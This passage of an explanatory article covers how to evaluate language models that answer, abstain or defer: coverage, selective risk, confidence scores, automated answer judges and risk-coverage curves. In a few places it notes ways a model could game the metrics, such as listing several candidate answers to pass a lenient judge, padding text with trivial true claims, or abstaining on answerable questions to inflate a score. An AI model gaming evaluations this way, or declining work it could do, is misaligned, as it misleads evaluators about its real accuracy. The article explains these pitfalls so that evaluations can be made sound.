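# Measuring how well language models choose when to answer, abstain or defer

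## What a model that may decline to answer is measured on

Selective prediction lets a predictive model withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. The model first produces an answer. A scoring procedure then gives that answer a *confidence score*, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. (Many papers instead report an uncertainty score, which is the same number with its sign reversed.) The system's operator picks a threshold, and the user sees only the answers that score at or above it.

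A model that can decline to answer is useful in fields where a mistake does far more harm than handing the case to a human. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, name finance, healthcare and law as such fields.

Under *abstention*, the system gives no answer and nobody else gets the question. Under *deferral*, the system passes the question to a *fallback*, which is a person or a stronger model, and the fallback's answer counts. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, train models to decide whether to defer before attempting a question. The model outputs either SELF-SOLVE or DELEGATE, and a stronger system handles the questions it delegates.

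Abstention also has a wider sense in the literature. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as refusal to answer and lists three grounds for refusing: the question has no clear answer, the model is not confident enough, or an answer would conflict with human values, for instance by compromising someone's safety. Selective prediction deals only with the model's own likelihood of error. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) distinguishes this from unanswerability. An unanswerable question is one that no system or person could answer from the material supplied, whereas a selective model should abstain whenever it would get the question wrong, even if most readers would find the question easy.

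### Coverage and selective risk

In this invented example, a model answers ten questions, and the table lists its answers from the most confident, A, to the least confident, J. A person has answered the same ten questions independently.

| Answer | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| A | right | right |
| B | right | wrong |
| C | right | right |
| D | wrong | right |
| E | right | right |
| F | right | right |
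| G | wrong | wrong |
| H | right | right |
| I | wrong | right |
| J | wrong | wrong |

The model is right on six of the ten and the person on seven. If the threshold is between F and G, the system gives answers A to F and holds back G to J. Two quantities describe the outcome.

*Coverage* = answers the model gives ÷ all questions = 6/10 = 60%

*Selective risk* = wrong answers among those given ÷ answers given = 1/6 ≈ 17%

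*Selective accuracy* is one minus selective risk, here 5/6 or about 83%. Withholding four answers cuts the error rate from 40% with no threshold to 17%, but one of the withheld answers, H, was correct.

The standard definitions come from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They write a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The function f gives the answer, and the function g equals 1 when the system accepts the answer and 0 when it does not. (Their general version also lets g take values in between, so that the system accepts with some probability.) With E for the average over questions and ℓ for the loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the definitions are:

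coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] ÷ E[g(X)]

The division in the second line matters because answer D is one error among six answers given but one among ten questions asked. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns against confusing these two rates when discussing conformal abstention. This statistical method can cap the probability of releasing a wrong answer, provided that future questions resemble those used to set the threshold. The cap applies to all questions, so a system that meets a 10% cap may still be wrong in one of every six answers a user sees.

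An evaluator has to report coverage and selective risk together, because neither means much alone. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that a model can trivially achieve zero risk by rejecting everything. Moving the threshold across its range gives a series of coverage and risk pairs, which form the risk-coverage curve.

Coverage and selective risk describe the outcome of abstention at this threshold, but not the outcome of deferral, because they don't depend on how accurate the fallback is. The model itself answers five of the ten questions correctly, and the fallback could answer anywhere from none to all of the four deferred questions correctly, so the combined system's accuracy is between 50% and 90%. Scoring deferral therefore requires the fallback's actual answers to the deferred questions, including its mistakes. An evaluator who assumes the fallback never errs will report 90% regardless of its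 real accuracy.

The table gives only the order of the confidence values because selection depends only on that order. If every score and the threshold were halved, the system would accept the same six answers. This separates selective prediction from *calibration*, which requires that answers given with 80% confidence be right 80% of the time. Luo and colleagues argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good selection, and two simple examples support them. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gives right answers 0.02 and wrong answers 0.01 is poorly calibrated, but any threshold between those two values selects exactly the right answers.

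Kamath and colleagues point out, however, that a model that is badly calibrated on some kinds of question but not on others will also rank its answers badly by confidence, because it will be more confident in some wrong answers than in correct ones. A calibration problem can therefore be a warning about selection, even though the two are different.

### From the reject option to language models

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered machines that read characters from worn or noisy print. His design has one channel for each character and another for rejection. He weighted errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. He also considered an alternative aim, the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate, which is close to how researchers compare methods today.

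The optimal policy is now known as Chow's rule. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) states that a model should reject when the probability of the most likely label falls below 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty for a rejection. To derive this, let the penalty for an error be 1 and let p be the probability that the most likely label is correct. The expected penalty is 1 − p for accepting that label and λ for rejecting. Rejecting therefore has the lower penalty when 1 − p > λ, or equivalently when p < 1 − λ. If the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the model should answer only when p is at least 0.8.

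This settles the matter if p is known, but it usually isn't. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe Chow's papers as dealing with the case in which the underlying distributions are fully known, and they asked what a learner can guarantee without that knowledge. They considered only noise-free problems, where some classifier in the set under consideration is always right. If that set is finite, a learner can guarantee zero errors by rejecting every case on which the classifiers that fit the training data disagree, and the share of questions it answers still approaches 100% as the data grow. This may not be possible if the set is infinite. With linear classifiers, for example, a learner that insists on zero risk must reject everything on some distributions.

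*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gave a practical way to apply the scheme to deep networks. It starts from a trained classifier and a target risk, and looks for a selection rule that meets the target at the highest possible coverage. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, sort the many existing designs by how the part that rejects relates to the part that predicts. A rejector can filter questions before they reach the predictor, examine the predictor's output, or form a single model with the predictor. Most confidence scores for language models belong to the second design.

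Kamath and colleagues trained a question-answering model on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD and questions from a different source, since users also ask about things outside the training data. The model's own probabilities were too high on the unfamiliar questions. Using these probabilities as the confidence score, the system could answer 48% of questions while keeping 80% of its answers right. A separately trained predictor of errors raised this to 56%. Perfectly ranking the same answers by correctness would have allowed 75%.

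More recently, Luo and colleagues have used the criterion in training. Their method rewards a language model for ranking right answers above wrong ones, whereas the usual methods reward correct answers or calibrated confidence.

### Where the confidence score comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. The simplest score, the *sequence probability*, is the product of these probabilities. Adding their logarithms gives the same ranking. Longer answers get lower scores simply because they contain more tokens. The *length-normalised* score corrects for this by taking the average log-probability per token. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, observe that this correction has little theoretical justification despite its empirical success. Using it amounts to assuming that long answers are no more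 uncertain than short ones, but when the expected answer is a name or a date, a long answer may well be a sign of uncertainty.

Other scores measure how much several sampled answers to the same question vary. *Predictive entropy* estimates the spread of the model's distribution over answers. It is low when one answer has nearly all the probability and high when many answers share it. However, it treats different wordings of the same answer as different answers. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy is 0.94, the same as it would be if the second answer were "Rome".

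*Semantic entropy* is their remedy, and it has three steps:

1. Sample a set of answers from the model.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. A smaller language model checks whether each of two answers follows from the other, given the question, and puts them together if both directions hold.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over groups.

In the Paris example, the two correct wordings are grouped into one meaning, which has probability 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33. The grouping step can make mistakes. When Kuhn and colleagues checked it against hand labels for 300 generated answers, it was 92.7% accurate on one question set and 95.5% accurate on another.

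A more direct approach is to ask the model. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced *P(True)*, in which the model proposes an answer and then receives a prompt asking whether that answer is correct. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "true". The method worked better when the prompt also included several of the model's other attempts. With *stated confidence*, the model writes out how sure it is, such as "90%". This method is convenient for commercial systems because it needs no access to the model's internals. However, both the survey by Wen and colleagues and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cite earlier work finding that the stated confidence is often too high.

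*Trained probes* are small predictors that learn from examples of the model's past successes and failures. Some use the model's internal activations. Kamath and colleagues' probe used seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. A related score, P(IK), short for "I know", estimates whether the model can answer a question and does not depend on any particular answer. Probes need labelled examples and may work less well on new tasks. The Anthropic researchers found that P(IK) generalised partially to new tasks but was less well calibrated on them.

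Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted accuracy better than the other scores they tried, including P(True), on language models from the OPT family. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared seven scores on four newer models and three sets of 100 questions, with human graders marking the answers, and found no consistent winner. Five scores came first in at least one of the twelve combinations of model and question set: stated confidence, P(True), sequence probability, length-normalised sequence probability, and a measure of how often sampled answers do not contradict the one given. Semantic entropy never came first, and plain predictive entropy came last in nine combinations. Some of these placings may be luck, since each combination had only 100 questions, but they give little support to the idea that one score will suit every model.

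### When many wordings are right

A clerk with the original could see at a glance whether Chow's machine had read a character correctly. Free-text answers are harder to grade. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The French capital is Paris" are all correct, and no list of reference answers can contain every acceptable wording. Some questions are also ambiguous, so two sensible readers may accept different answers. Even human graders do not fully agree. Ilia and Aziz had two people mark the same answers and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.88 on factual trivia and 0.75 on ambiguous questions.

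Human marking is also slow and expensive, so researchers usually use a *judge*, an automated rule or another language model that marks each answer right or wrong. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. They found that 61 used automated judges, and only 14 of those checked the judge against human marks.

"Right" and "wrong" in an evaluation of free text are therefore estimates, and errors in them affect every quantity computed from them. If a judge mistakenly marked answer D right, the measured selective risk at the threshold between F and G would be zero. If it marked D wrong but also marked A wrong because of an unusual phrasing, the measured risk would be two errors in six, even though the model, its answers and its confidence scores were the same. The table of ten answers uses the marks that careful human graders would give, which few published evaluations have.

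## Grading free-text answers as right or wrong

Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers from 2020 to March 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. Automated judges were used in 91% of the papers, but only 23% of those papers checked them against human judgments. Language models were the most common judges, used in 26 papers. Nineteen papers measured how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, 14 looked for an exact or near-exact match, and 11 used a numerical measure of similar meaning. Some papers used more than one judge. In seven papers, Ilia and Aziz could not tell what the judge was.

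All these judges use a reference answer that comes with the question set. Many return a score instead of a verdict, so the evaluator also needs a *cut-off*, the lowest score at which an answer counts as right. The cut-off is separate from the confidence threshold, which determines whether the user sees the answer.

### Judges that match words

An *exact match* judge takes the answer and the references and returns yes or no, so it needs no cut-off. Ilia and Aziz's version ignores capitalization and surrounding spaces, then checks whether the answer is identical to any reference. This judge rarely accepts a wrong answer, but a single extra word can make it reject a correct one.

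Word-overlap judges are more forgiving. The most popular is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the answer has a words and the reference has r words, then:

precision = L ÷ a

recall = L ÷ r

F1 = 2L ÷ (a + r)

Most evaluations use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose the question is who piloted the first powered aeroplane flight in 1903, and the reference answer is "Orville Wright".

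| Answer | Truth | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orville Wright | right | right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Orville Wright piloted the first powered flight | right | wrong | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Wilbur Wright | wrong | wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wilbur Wright, not Orville Wright | wrong | wrong | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, ROUGE-L F1 marks the correct sentence wrong and both wrong answers right. No cut-off grades all three correctly, because both wrong answers score higher than the correct sentence.

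The sentence loses marks only for its length. With a two-word reference, an n-word answer that contains both reference words in order scores 4 ÷ (n + 2). The longest such answer that passes has 3 words at a cut-off of 0.7, 6 at 0.5, 11 at 0.3 and 38 at 0.1. Published evaluations have used cut-offs across this range.

Language models routinely give long answers to questions whose reference answers are short. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) used a common set-up in which the prompt asks for a brief but complete sentence. They point out that word-overlap measures were first used in question answering on systems trained to give answers in the same form as the references. General-purpose language models have not been trained to do this.

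ROUGE-L recall avoids the length problem because it doesn't divide by the number of words in the answer. Santilli and colleagues used it with a cut-off of 1, which requires every word of the reference to appear in the answer in order. The correct sentence in the table then passes, but so does "Wilbur Wright, not Orville Wright". A model could also exploit this judge by listing several candidate answers, since only one has to be correct.

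A related measure, named after the SQuAD question set, computes F1 from shared words, ignoring their order. It has the same weakness with long answers. A typical cut-off for counting an answer as right is 0.3.

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, compares runs of one to four words, so it rewards longer matching phrases. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation*, found a serious fault in widely used implementations of BLEU and of ROUGE-2, a version of ROUGE that counts shared word pairs. They return zero whenever the answer or the reference is shorter than two words for ROUGE-2 or four words for BLEU.

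Most references in the question sets examined have only one or two words. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "Paris", ROUGE-2 and BLEU both return zero. If the reference is "Orville Wright", ROUGE-2 works, but BLEU returns zero for every possible answer, including an identical one.

The two measures agreed with each other more than with other word-overlap measures, as one would expect if both give zero to many of the same answers. Their agreement is not a sign that they are reliable.

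### Judges that compare meaning

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. SentenceBERT produces one embedding for the answer and one for the reference, and the judge's score is the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. BERTScore instead matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, and combines the similarities into precision, recall and F1.

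SentenceBERT and BERTScore both need a cut-off, and neither has an obvious one. Earlier work used 0.9 for SentenceBERT, and Santilli and colleagues also tried 0.4. For BERTScore they chose 0.8 because it agreed best with their human graders, but evaluators without human marks can't choose a cut-off this way. A more basic difficulty is that two different answers can have similar meanings. "Orville Wright" and "Wilbur Wright" name brothers who worked on the same aeroplane, so their embeddings may be close even when only one name is correct.

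*Trained alignment models* address this more directly. AlignScore scores how well the content of one text agrees with another. Its developers trained it on data from seven tasks, including fact verification, paraphrasing and question answering. The usual cut-off is 0.5, but Santilli and colleagues found that it agreed closely with people across a range of cut-offs and question sets. Its scores also did not depend on the length of the answer.

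Ielanskyi and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they compared how different judges ranked a set of uncertainty methods. AlignScore's rankings never resembled those of the other judges. They had used the "base" version with its default settings, and thought that adjustments might bring its rankings closer to the others. They compared the automated judges only with one another, not with people, so AlignScore may still have been right. But Santilli and colleagues' result may not hold for every version of AlignScore.

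The remaining option is to give a general-purpose language model the question, the reference and the answer, and ask for a yes or no. This needs no cut-off, but the wording of the prompt partly determines which answers count as correct, as a cut-off would. Ielanskyi and colleagues used one wording that asks whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected answer, and another that presents the reference as an example and asks whether the proposed answer is correct.

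When many answers are acceptable, an answer can be correct without matching the reference. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested this on COLLIE, a set of tasks in which a text must meet stated constraints and a program can check exactly whether it does. A correct text may share nothing with the reference except that both meet the constraints. Individual judges did not allow for this unless the prompt covered it.

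A prompted judge can also give a different mark when asked again, because its output is randomly sampled. And the evaluator needs a rule for turning the judge's reply into a mark. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted an answer as right if the word "yes" appeared anywhere in the judge's output, which was usually only two or three tokens long.

Santilli and colleagues list cost as a drawback of language-model judges, but the cost can be low for short answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues, for example, spent about $40 on all the judge calls in their experiments.

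### Agreement with people

Santilli and colleagues checked their judges on 450 answers, 150 from each of three sets of factual questions. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the answers, and four people graded each one. The prompted judge and AlignScore agreed most closely with their grades, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1. Most of the other word-overlap and embedding judges did poorly. Some showed no agreement beyond chance, because a badly chosen cut-off can give nearly every answer the same grade.

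Two features of the set-up may have helped the prompted judge. It was Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family as the one that wrote the answers, and the human graders had almost the same instructions as it did. The graders had to decide whether the answer meant the same as the reference, without using their own knowledge or looking anything up. The experiment therefore measures how well a judge can match an answer to a reference. If the reference is wrong or out of date, the graders and the judge will agree on the wrong mark.

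Ilia and Aziz scored judges with a different kind of F1. Its precision is the share of answers the judge marks right that people also mark right, and its recall is the share of correct answers that the judge marks right. They called a judge good if its F1 was above 0.7, medium between 0.3 and 0.7, and bad below 0.3.

For trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B, exact match and BLEU with a cut-off of 0.6 were bad judges. ROUGE-L was a medium judge with a cut-off of 0.3 and a good one with a cut-off of 0.1. Both prompted judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B itself, were good. Embedding judges also tended to do well across the question sets, but only "for one threshold or another". This is compatible with the poor results that Santilli and colleagues report for them, because such a judge is of little use to someone who doesn't know which cut-off works best.

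Santilli and colleagues found that the best cut-off also varies with the question set and with how wordy the answers are. So a cut-off taken from an earlier paper may not suit a new model, even on the same questions.

A high F1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge can get one by being lenient. Six of the ten answers in the previous section are right. A judge that marks all ten right has a precision of 6/10, a recall of 6/6 and an F1 of 0.75, which is enough to count as good, but its Cohen's kappa is zero. ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.1 is much less lenient than that, but it still easily passes "Wilbur Wright" because the surname matches. Such leniency may account for some of its good F1.

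An evaluator can guard against this by separately reporting how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. Ilia and Aziz estimate both rates before combining them into F1. They had only 100 marked answers for each combination of model and question set, and found that a fairly small number of human marks was enough to tell good judges from bad. The effort of marking answers is therefore a weak reason to skip the check. However, a judge that agrees well with people overall can still favour some confidence scores over others.

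Human graders also need rules, which affect the results. Ilia and Aziz told their graders to mark a refusal, such as "I don't know", as incorrect. That makes sense for measuring accuracy but is awkward for measuring abstention. Suppose answer D in the table of ten was a refusal. With the threshold between F and G, counting it as a wrong answer gives 60% coverage and 17% selective risk, while counting it as an abstention gives 50% coverage and zero selective risk. An evaluator has to say which convention applies, particularly when comparing a model that often refuses in words with one that always produces an answer.

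Another of their rules is that if an answer contains the correct response, the grader need not check its other claims unless they are nonsensical. "Orville Wright piloted the first powered flight, which lasted an hour" would therefore count as right, although the flight lasted only about twelve seconds. For trivia questions, this rule saves a lot of work with little downside. It is much harder to defend for answers that consist mostly of additional claims.

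### Long answers and partial credit

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) observes that most work on uncertainty in generated text covers outputs of a few tokens at most, and that the resulting methods do not transfer well to long text. The definitions of coverage and selective risk can be applied to long text, but only after the evaluator has chosen what to count.

In this invented example, a model writes four biographies and the system withholds the fourth because its confidence score is too low.

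| Biography | Claims | Wrong claims | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 20 | 6 | yes |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | no |

An evaluator could grade a biography as wrong if it contains any wrong claim. The evaluator could instead give *partial credit*, where the loss for a biography is the share of its claims that are wrong. The evaluator could also pool the claims from all the biographies and score each claim separately.

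| Unit of grading | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whole biography, no errors allowed | 3/4 = 75% | 2/3 ≈ 67% |
| Whole biography, partial credit | 3/4 = 75% | (0.1 + 0 + 0.3)/3 ≈ 13% |
| Single claim | 35/40 ≈ 88% | 7/35 = 20% |

The text and the decision to withhold are the same in all three rows, but the selective risk ranges from 13% to 67%. Strict grading suits a user who will rely on the whole document. It also penalises length, since a biography with 20 claims has more chances to fail than one with five. Partial credit weights each biography equally, whereas claim counting weights each claim equally, so the long, error-prone third biography raises the risk in the last row.

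Existing theory already allows for partial credit. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026), which deals with models that match images with captions or labels, defines risk as the average loss over the examples the system answers, where the loss can be any number. If every loss is 0 or 1, this is the selective risk of the previous section.

Under the same definition, an evaluator could skip the cut-off and use one minus the ROUGE-L score as the loss. I don't think this would be better for short factual answers, because the loss would include ROUGE-L's errors. The correct sentence about Orville Wright, for example, would have a loss of 0.56.

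To count claims, the judge must divide the text into claims and check each one against a source. FActScore, which four of the 67 surveyed papers used, does this and reports the share of claims that the source supports. These steps add ways for the judge to make mistakes, since it may split a sentence badly or mark a true claim wrong because the source doesn't mention it.

Claim counting also rewards padding. If the model added 35 obvious, true claims to the three released biographies, the claim-level risk would fall from 20% to 10% without any errors being corrected. Omissions do not affect the score, because coverage here is a share of the claims the model wrote, not the claims a good biography would contain.

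With a confidence score for every claim, the system can also withhold individual claims instead of whole biographies. Suppose it deletes the ten least confident of the 40 claims and eight of those are wrong, leaving two wrong claims among the other 30. Claim-level coverage is then 75% and selective risk is 2/30, or about 7%. This 75% means that the biographies are on average a quarter shorter, whereas in the strict and partial-credit rows of the table it meant that one person in four had no biography, so the two coverage figures should not be plotted on the same axis.

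A system can also make a doubtful claim vaguer, for instance by replacing an exact date with a decade. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* studies this option, starting its formal treatment from selective prediction. Vaguer claims are easier to get right, so selective risk falls. If each vague claim still counts as fully covered, coverage stays the same even though the reader has lost information. A fair measure has to reduce coverage for the lost detail, and how much to reduce it is a judgement about what readers need.

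### Ambiguous questions and divided graders

For ambiguous questions, Ilia and Aziz accept any answer that contains at least one of the reference answers. This is lenient, because a user who meant the question differently would consider some of those answers wrong.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two reasons for not answering. Its test, UA-Bench, has over 3,500 questions from six datasets. For each question, the model must give an answer, declare the question ambiguous or incomplete ("Data Uncertain"), or declare it beyond its own abilities ("Model Uncertain"). The distinction matters because an ambiguous question needs clarification from the user, while one that is too hard for the model needs a tool or some other help.

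Each kind of declaration gets its own F1 score, and the two scores can differ widely. On questions that require knowledge, Qwen3-8B scored 69.8% at recognising flawed questions and 4.0% at recognising its own limits. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0% and 29.0%.

These results suggest a problem for any evaluation that mixes questions that have a right answer with questions that don't. If a question has no right answer, every attempt to answer it counts as an error and abstaining is always correct. A model that is good at detecting flawed questions can then achieve a low selective risk even if it is very poor at detecting its own mistakes. Reporting results for the two groups separately avoids this problem.

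Ren and colleagues calculate the score for recognising limits over flawed questions and answerable questions that the model failed to solve. A model that abstains has not solved the question, so every needless abstention seems to count in its favour. A model that declared all the answerable questions too hard would have perfect recall and an accuracy of zero. Ren and colleagues report accuracy next to the F1 scores, and readers should consider them together.

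Even with clear questions and careful rules, graders sometimes disagree. In their analysis of answer length, Santilli and colleagues kept only the answers on which all four graders agreed. This gives cleaner grades but removes borderline answers, which may also be the hardest for automated judges. A majority vote keeps those answers but hides the graders' disagreement.

Ilia and Aziz instead treat each answer's correctness as a probability. They add half a vote to both "right" and "wrong" before counting, so an answer that one grader has marked right gets an average probability of 1.5/2, or 0.75. A second grader who agrees raises it to 2.5/3, or about 0.83, and one who disagrees lowers it to 0.5.

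An evaluator can reflect such a disagreement in the selective risk. If two graders disagree only about answer D, the risk at the threshold between F and G is 17% according to one grader and zero according to the other. Counting D as half an error gives 0.5/6, or about 8%. With only six answers above the threshold, the range from zero to 17% would be more informative than any of these single figures.

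## Drawing the risk-coverage curve and reducing it to a number

Once every answer has a mark and a confidence score, an evaluator can draw the risk-coverage curve without running the model again:

1. Sort the answers from the highest confidence score to the lowest.
2. Accept the top answer, then the top two, and so on until all are in.
3. After each step, record the coverage and the selective risk.

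For the ten answers introduced at the start, these steps give the following table. The last column is the *generalised risk*, which is the number of accepted errors divided by the total number of questions, ten, instead of by the number of answers accepted so far.

| Last answer accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
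| B (right) | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| C (right) | 30% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| D (wrong) | 40% | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| E (right) | 50% | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| F (right) | 60% | 1 | 17% | 10% |
| G (wrong) | 70% | 2 | 29% | 20% |
| H (right) | 80% | 2 | 25% | 20% |
| I (wrong) | 90% | 3 | 33% | 30% |
| J (wrong) | 100% | 4 | 40% | 40% |

Selective risk jumps at each error and falls as correct answers follow, so the curve is jagged. Some points on it are bad places to stop. Stopping at D gives 40% coverage and 25% risk, while continuing to F gives more answers and a lower risk. The jags matter less when there are many questions. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, drew the curve for 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, a standard image-recognition test. Selective risk was about 6% at half coverage and climbed steadily to 29% at full coverage.

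### Tied scores

Sorting is ambiguous when several answers have the same score, which happens often with language models. Semantic entropy, for example, is zero whenever all the sampled answers mean the same thing. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the small model Qwen3-4B's answers to trivia questions had zero semantic entropy, and that some of these were right and some wrong.

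Suppose D, E and F have the same score. If the software leaves tied answers in file order, the selective risk at 40% coverage is 25% if D comes first of the three and zero otherwise. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) points out this fault in code by Geifman and colleagues, and draws one point per distinct score instead. That matches what an operator can do, since any threshold that accepts D also accepts E and F.

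The alternative is to average over random orderings of the tied answers. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) averages over 50 random draws. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses the exact expected value, which needs no draws. If *a* answers containing *e* errors rank above a group of *m* tied answers containing *w* errors, then after accepting *j* answers from the group:

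expected selective risk = (e + j × w/m) ÷ (a + j)

With D, E and F tied, the expected risk is 8% after one of them, 13% after two and 17% after all three. A straight line between the two achievable points, at 30% and 60% coverage, would slightly underestimate the risk at the steps in between, giving 6% and 11%.

A large tie at the top of the ranking also limits how far abstention can reduce risk. If 40% of the answers share the highest score and a fifth of those are wrong, the strictest usable threshold still leaves a risk of 20%. Phillips and colleagues found a similar lower limit with another small model, Ministral 8B, on biomedical questions. Entropy-based scores distinguished so poorly among its confident answers that selective risk stayed above 15% at any useful coverage. Adding a trained probe lowered that limit.

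### Reading the curve at one point

An evaluator can report the risk at a fixed coverage or the coverage at a fixed risk. Both require a convention. For risk at a fixed coverage, *ShiftGuard* rounds the number of accepted answers up, so 75% of ten answers means eight. Coverage at a fixed risk usually means the largest coverage at which the risk meets the target. With a target of 20%, that is 60% for the ten answers. An evaluator who stops the first time the risk exceeds the target would report 30%, because D raises the risk to 25%.

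*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) reports both kinds of reading for several small language models. The figures below are for Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions that can be graded without a judge.

| Confidence score | Error at 50% coverage | Error at 80% coverage | Coverage at 20% error | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 36.2% | 36.9% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
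| Self-verification | 12.1% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 46.3% |
| Sequence probability | 14.8% | 23.5% | 67.9% | 33.4% |

Self-verification, a form of P(True), here rates the same answers as the length-normalised probability, so the top two rows differ only in how they rank those answers. Self-verification reduces the error at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. It also raises the coverage at 10% error from 0.9% to 46.3%, which looks like a much larger improvement even though both comparisons come from the same two curves. The length-normalised curve is almost flat, with an error of 36% at half coverage and 40% at full coverage. Its error falls below 10% only among the few highest-ranked answers, where one or two mistakes decide the result, so coverage at a strict error target is unreliable for a score that ranks answers badly.

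Sequence probability has a lower error than self-verification at 80% coverage but a higher error at 50%. Their curves therefore cross, and the better choice depends on what share of the questions the system has to answer. The comparison also involves different answers, because for the sequence-probability row Phalod let the model pick the option with the highest sequence probability, which is not always the one with the highest length-normalised probability.

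At 80% coverage, a better confidence score alone could not have closed the gap between self-verification and sequence probability. The answers scored by self-verification are wrong on 39.8% of questions. If a perfect score withheld a fifth of the answers, all of them wrong, errors would remain on 19.8% of questions. That is an error rate of 24.8% among the answers given, still above the 23.5% for sequence probability. So at least part of the advantage of sequence probability comes from picking better answers.

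Coverage at fixed risk has a further weakness when the evaluator sets the threshold using the marks on the test questions, which an operator will not have in advance. Phillips and colleagues choose the threshold on separate questions and then measure how far the risk on the test questions lies from the target. They average this gap over targets from 5% to 30% and call the result *target calibration error*. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which studies how to identify molecules from mass spectra, also fixes the threshold first, then reports coverage on held-out data and checks that the risk there does not exceed the target.

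### The area under the curve

To compare methods without choosing a coverage, researchers usually report the *area under the risk-coverage curve*, or AURC. Geifman and colleagues define it as the average selective risk over all N steps:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) ÷ N

where R_k is the selective risk after accepting k answers. For the ten answers this is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.17 + 0.29 + 0.25 + 0.33 + 0.40) ÷ 10 = 0.189. Lower is better.

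The *area under the accuracy-coverage curve* uses selective accuracy in place of selective risk. It equals one minus AURC, or 0.811 in this example. The label "AURC" doesn't always show which of the two areas a paper reports. *Cycles of Thought* (2024), a study of language-model confidence, plots accuracy but still calls the area AURC, so a higher value is better in that paper.

Other papers treat AURC as an integral. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), for example, approximates it by the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. The evaluator then has to choose how to handle zero coverage, where selective risk is undefined because it would require dividing by zero answers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* describes an implementation in which the risk dropped to zero below the lowest-coverage point, which favours any confidence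 score that gives many answers the same top value. The paper's own code keeps the risk at that point constant down to zero coverage. Phalod starts the curve at a risk of 100%. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) starts it at the first answer and divides the area by the remaining coverage range.

For the ten answers, these last three conventions give 0.169, 0.219 and 0.187, compared with 0.189 for the plain average. With a thousand answers, the differences would be below 0.001. The differences matter mainly for small test sets and for papers that copy another paper's value instead of recomputing it.

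The Pap smear study has five groups of test images, and the researchers rescaled the confidence values separately for each group. Sorting all the images together mixes values on different scales, so the pooled AURC can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate AURCs. An evaluator who pools several question sets or several models faces the same problem.

### Accuracy and ordering

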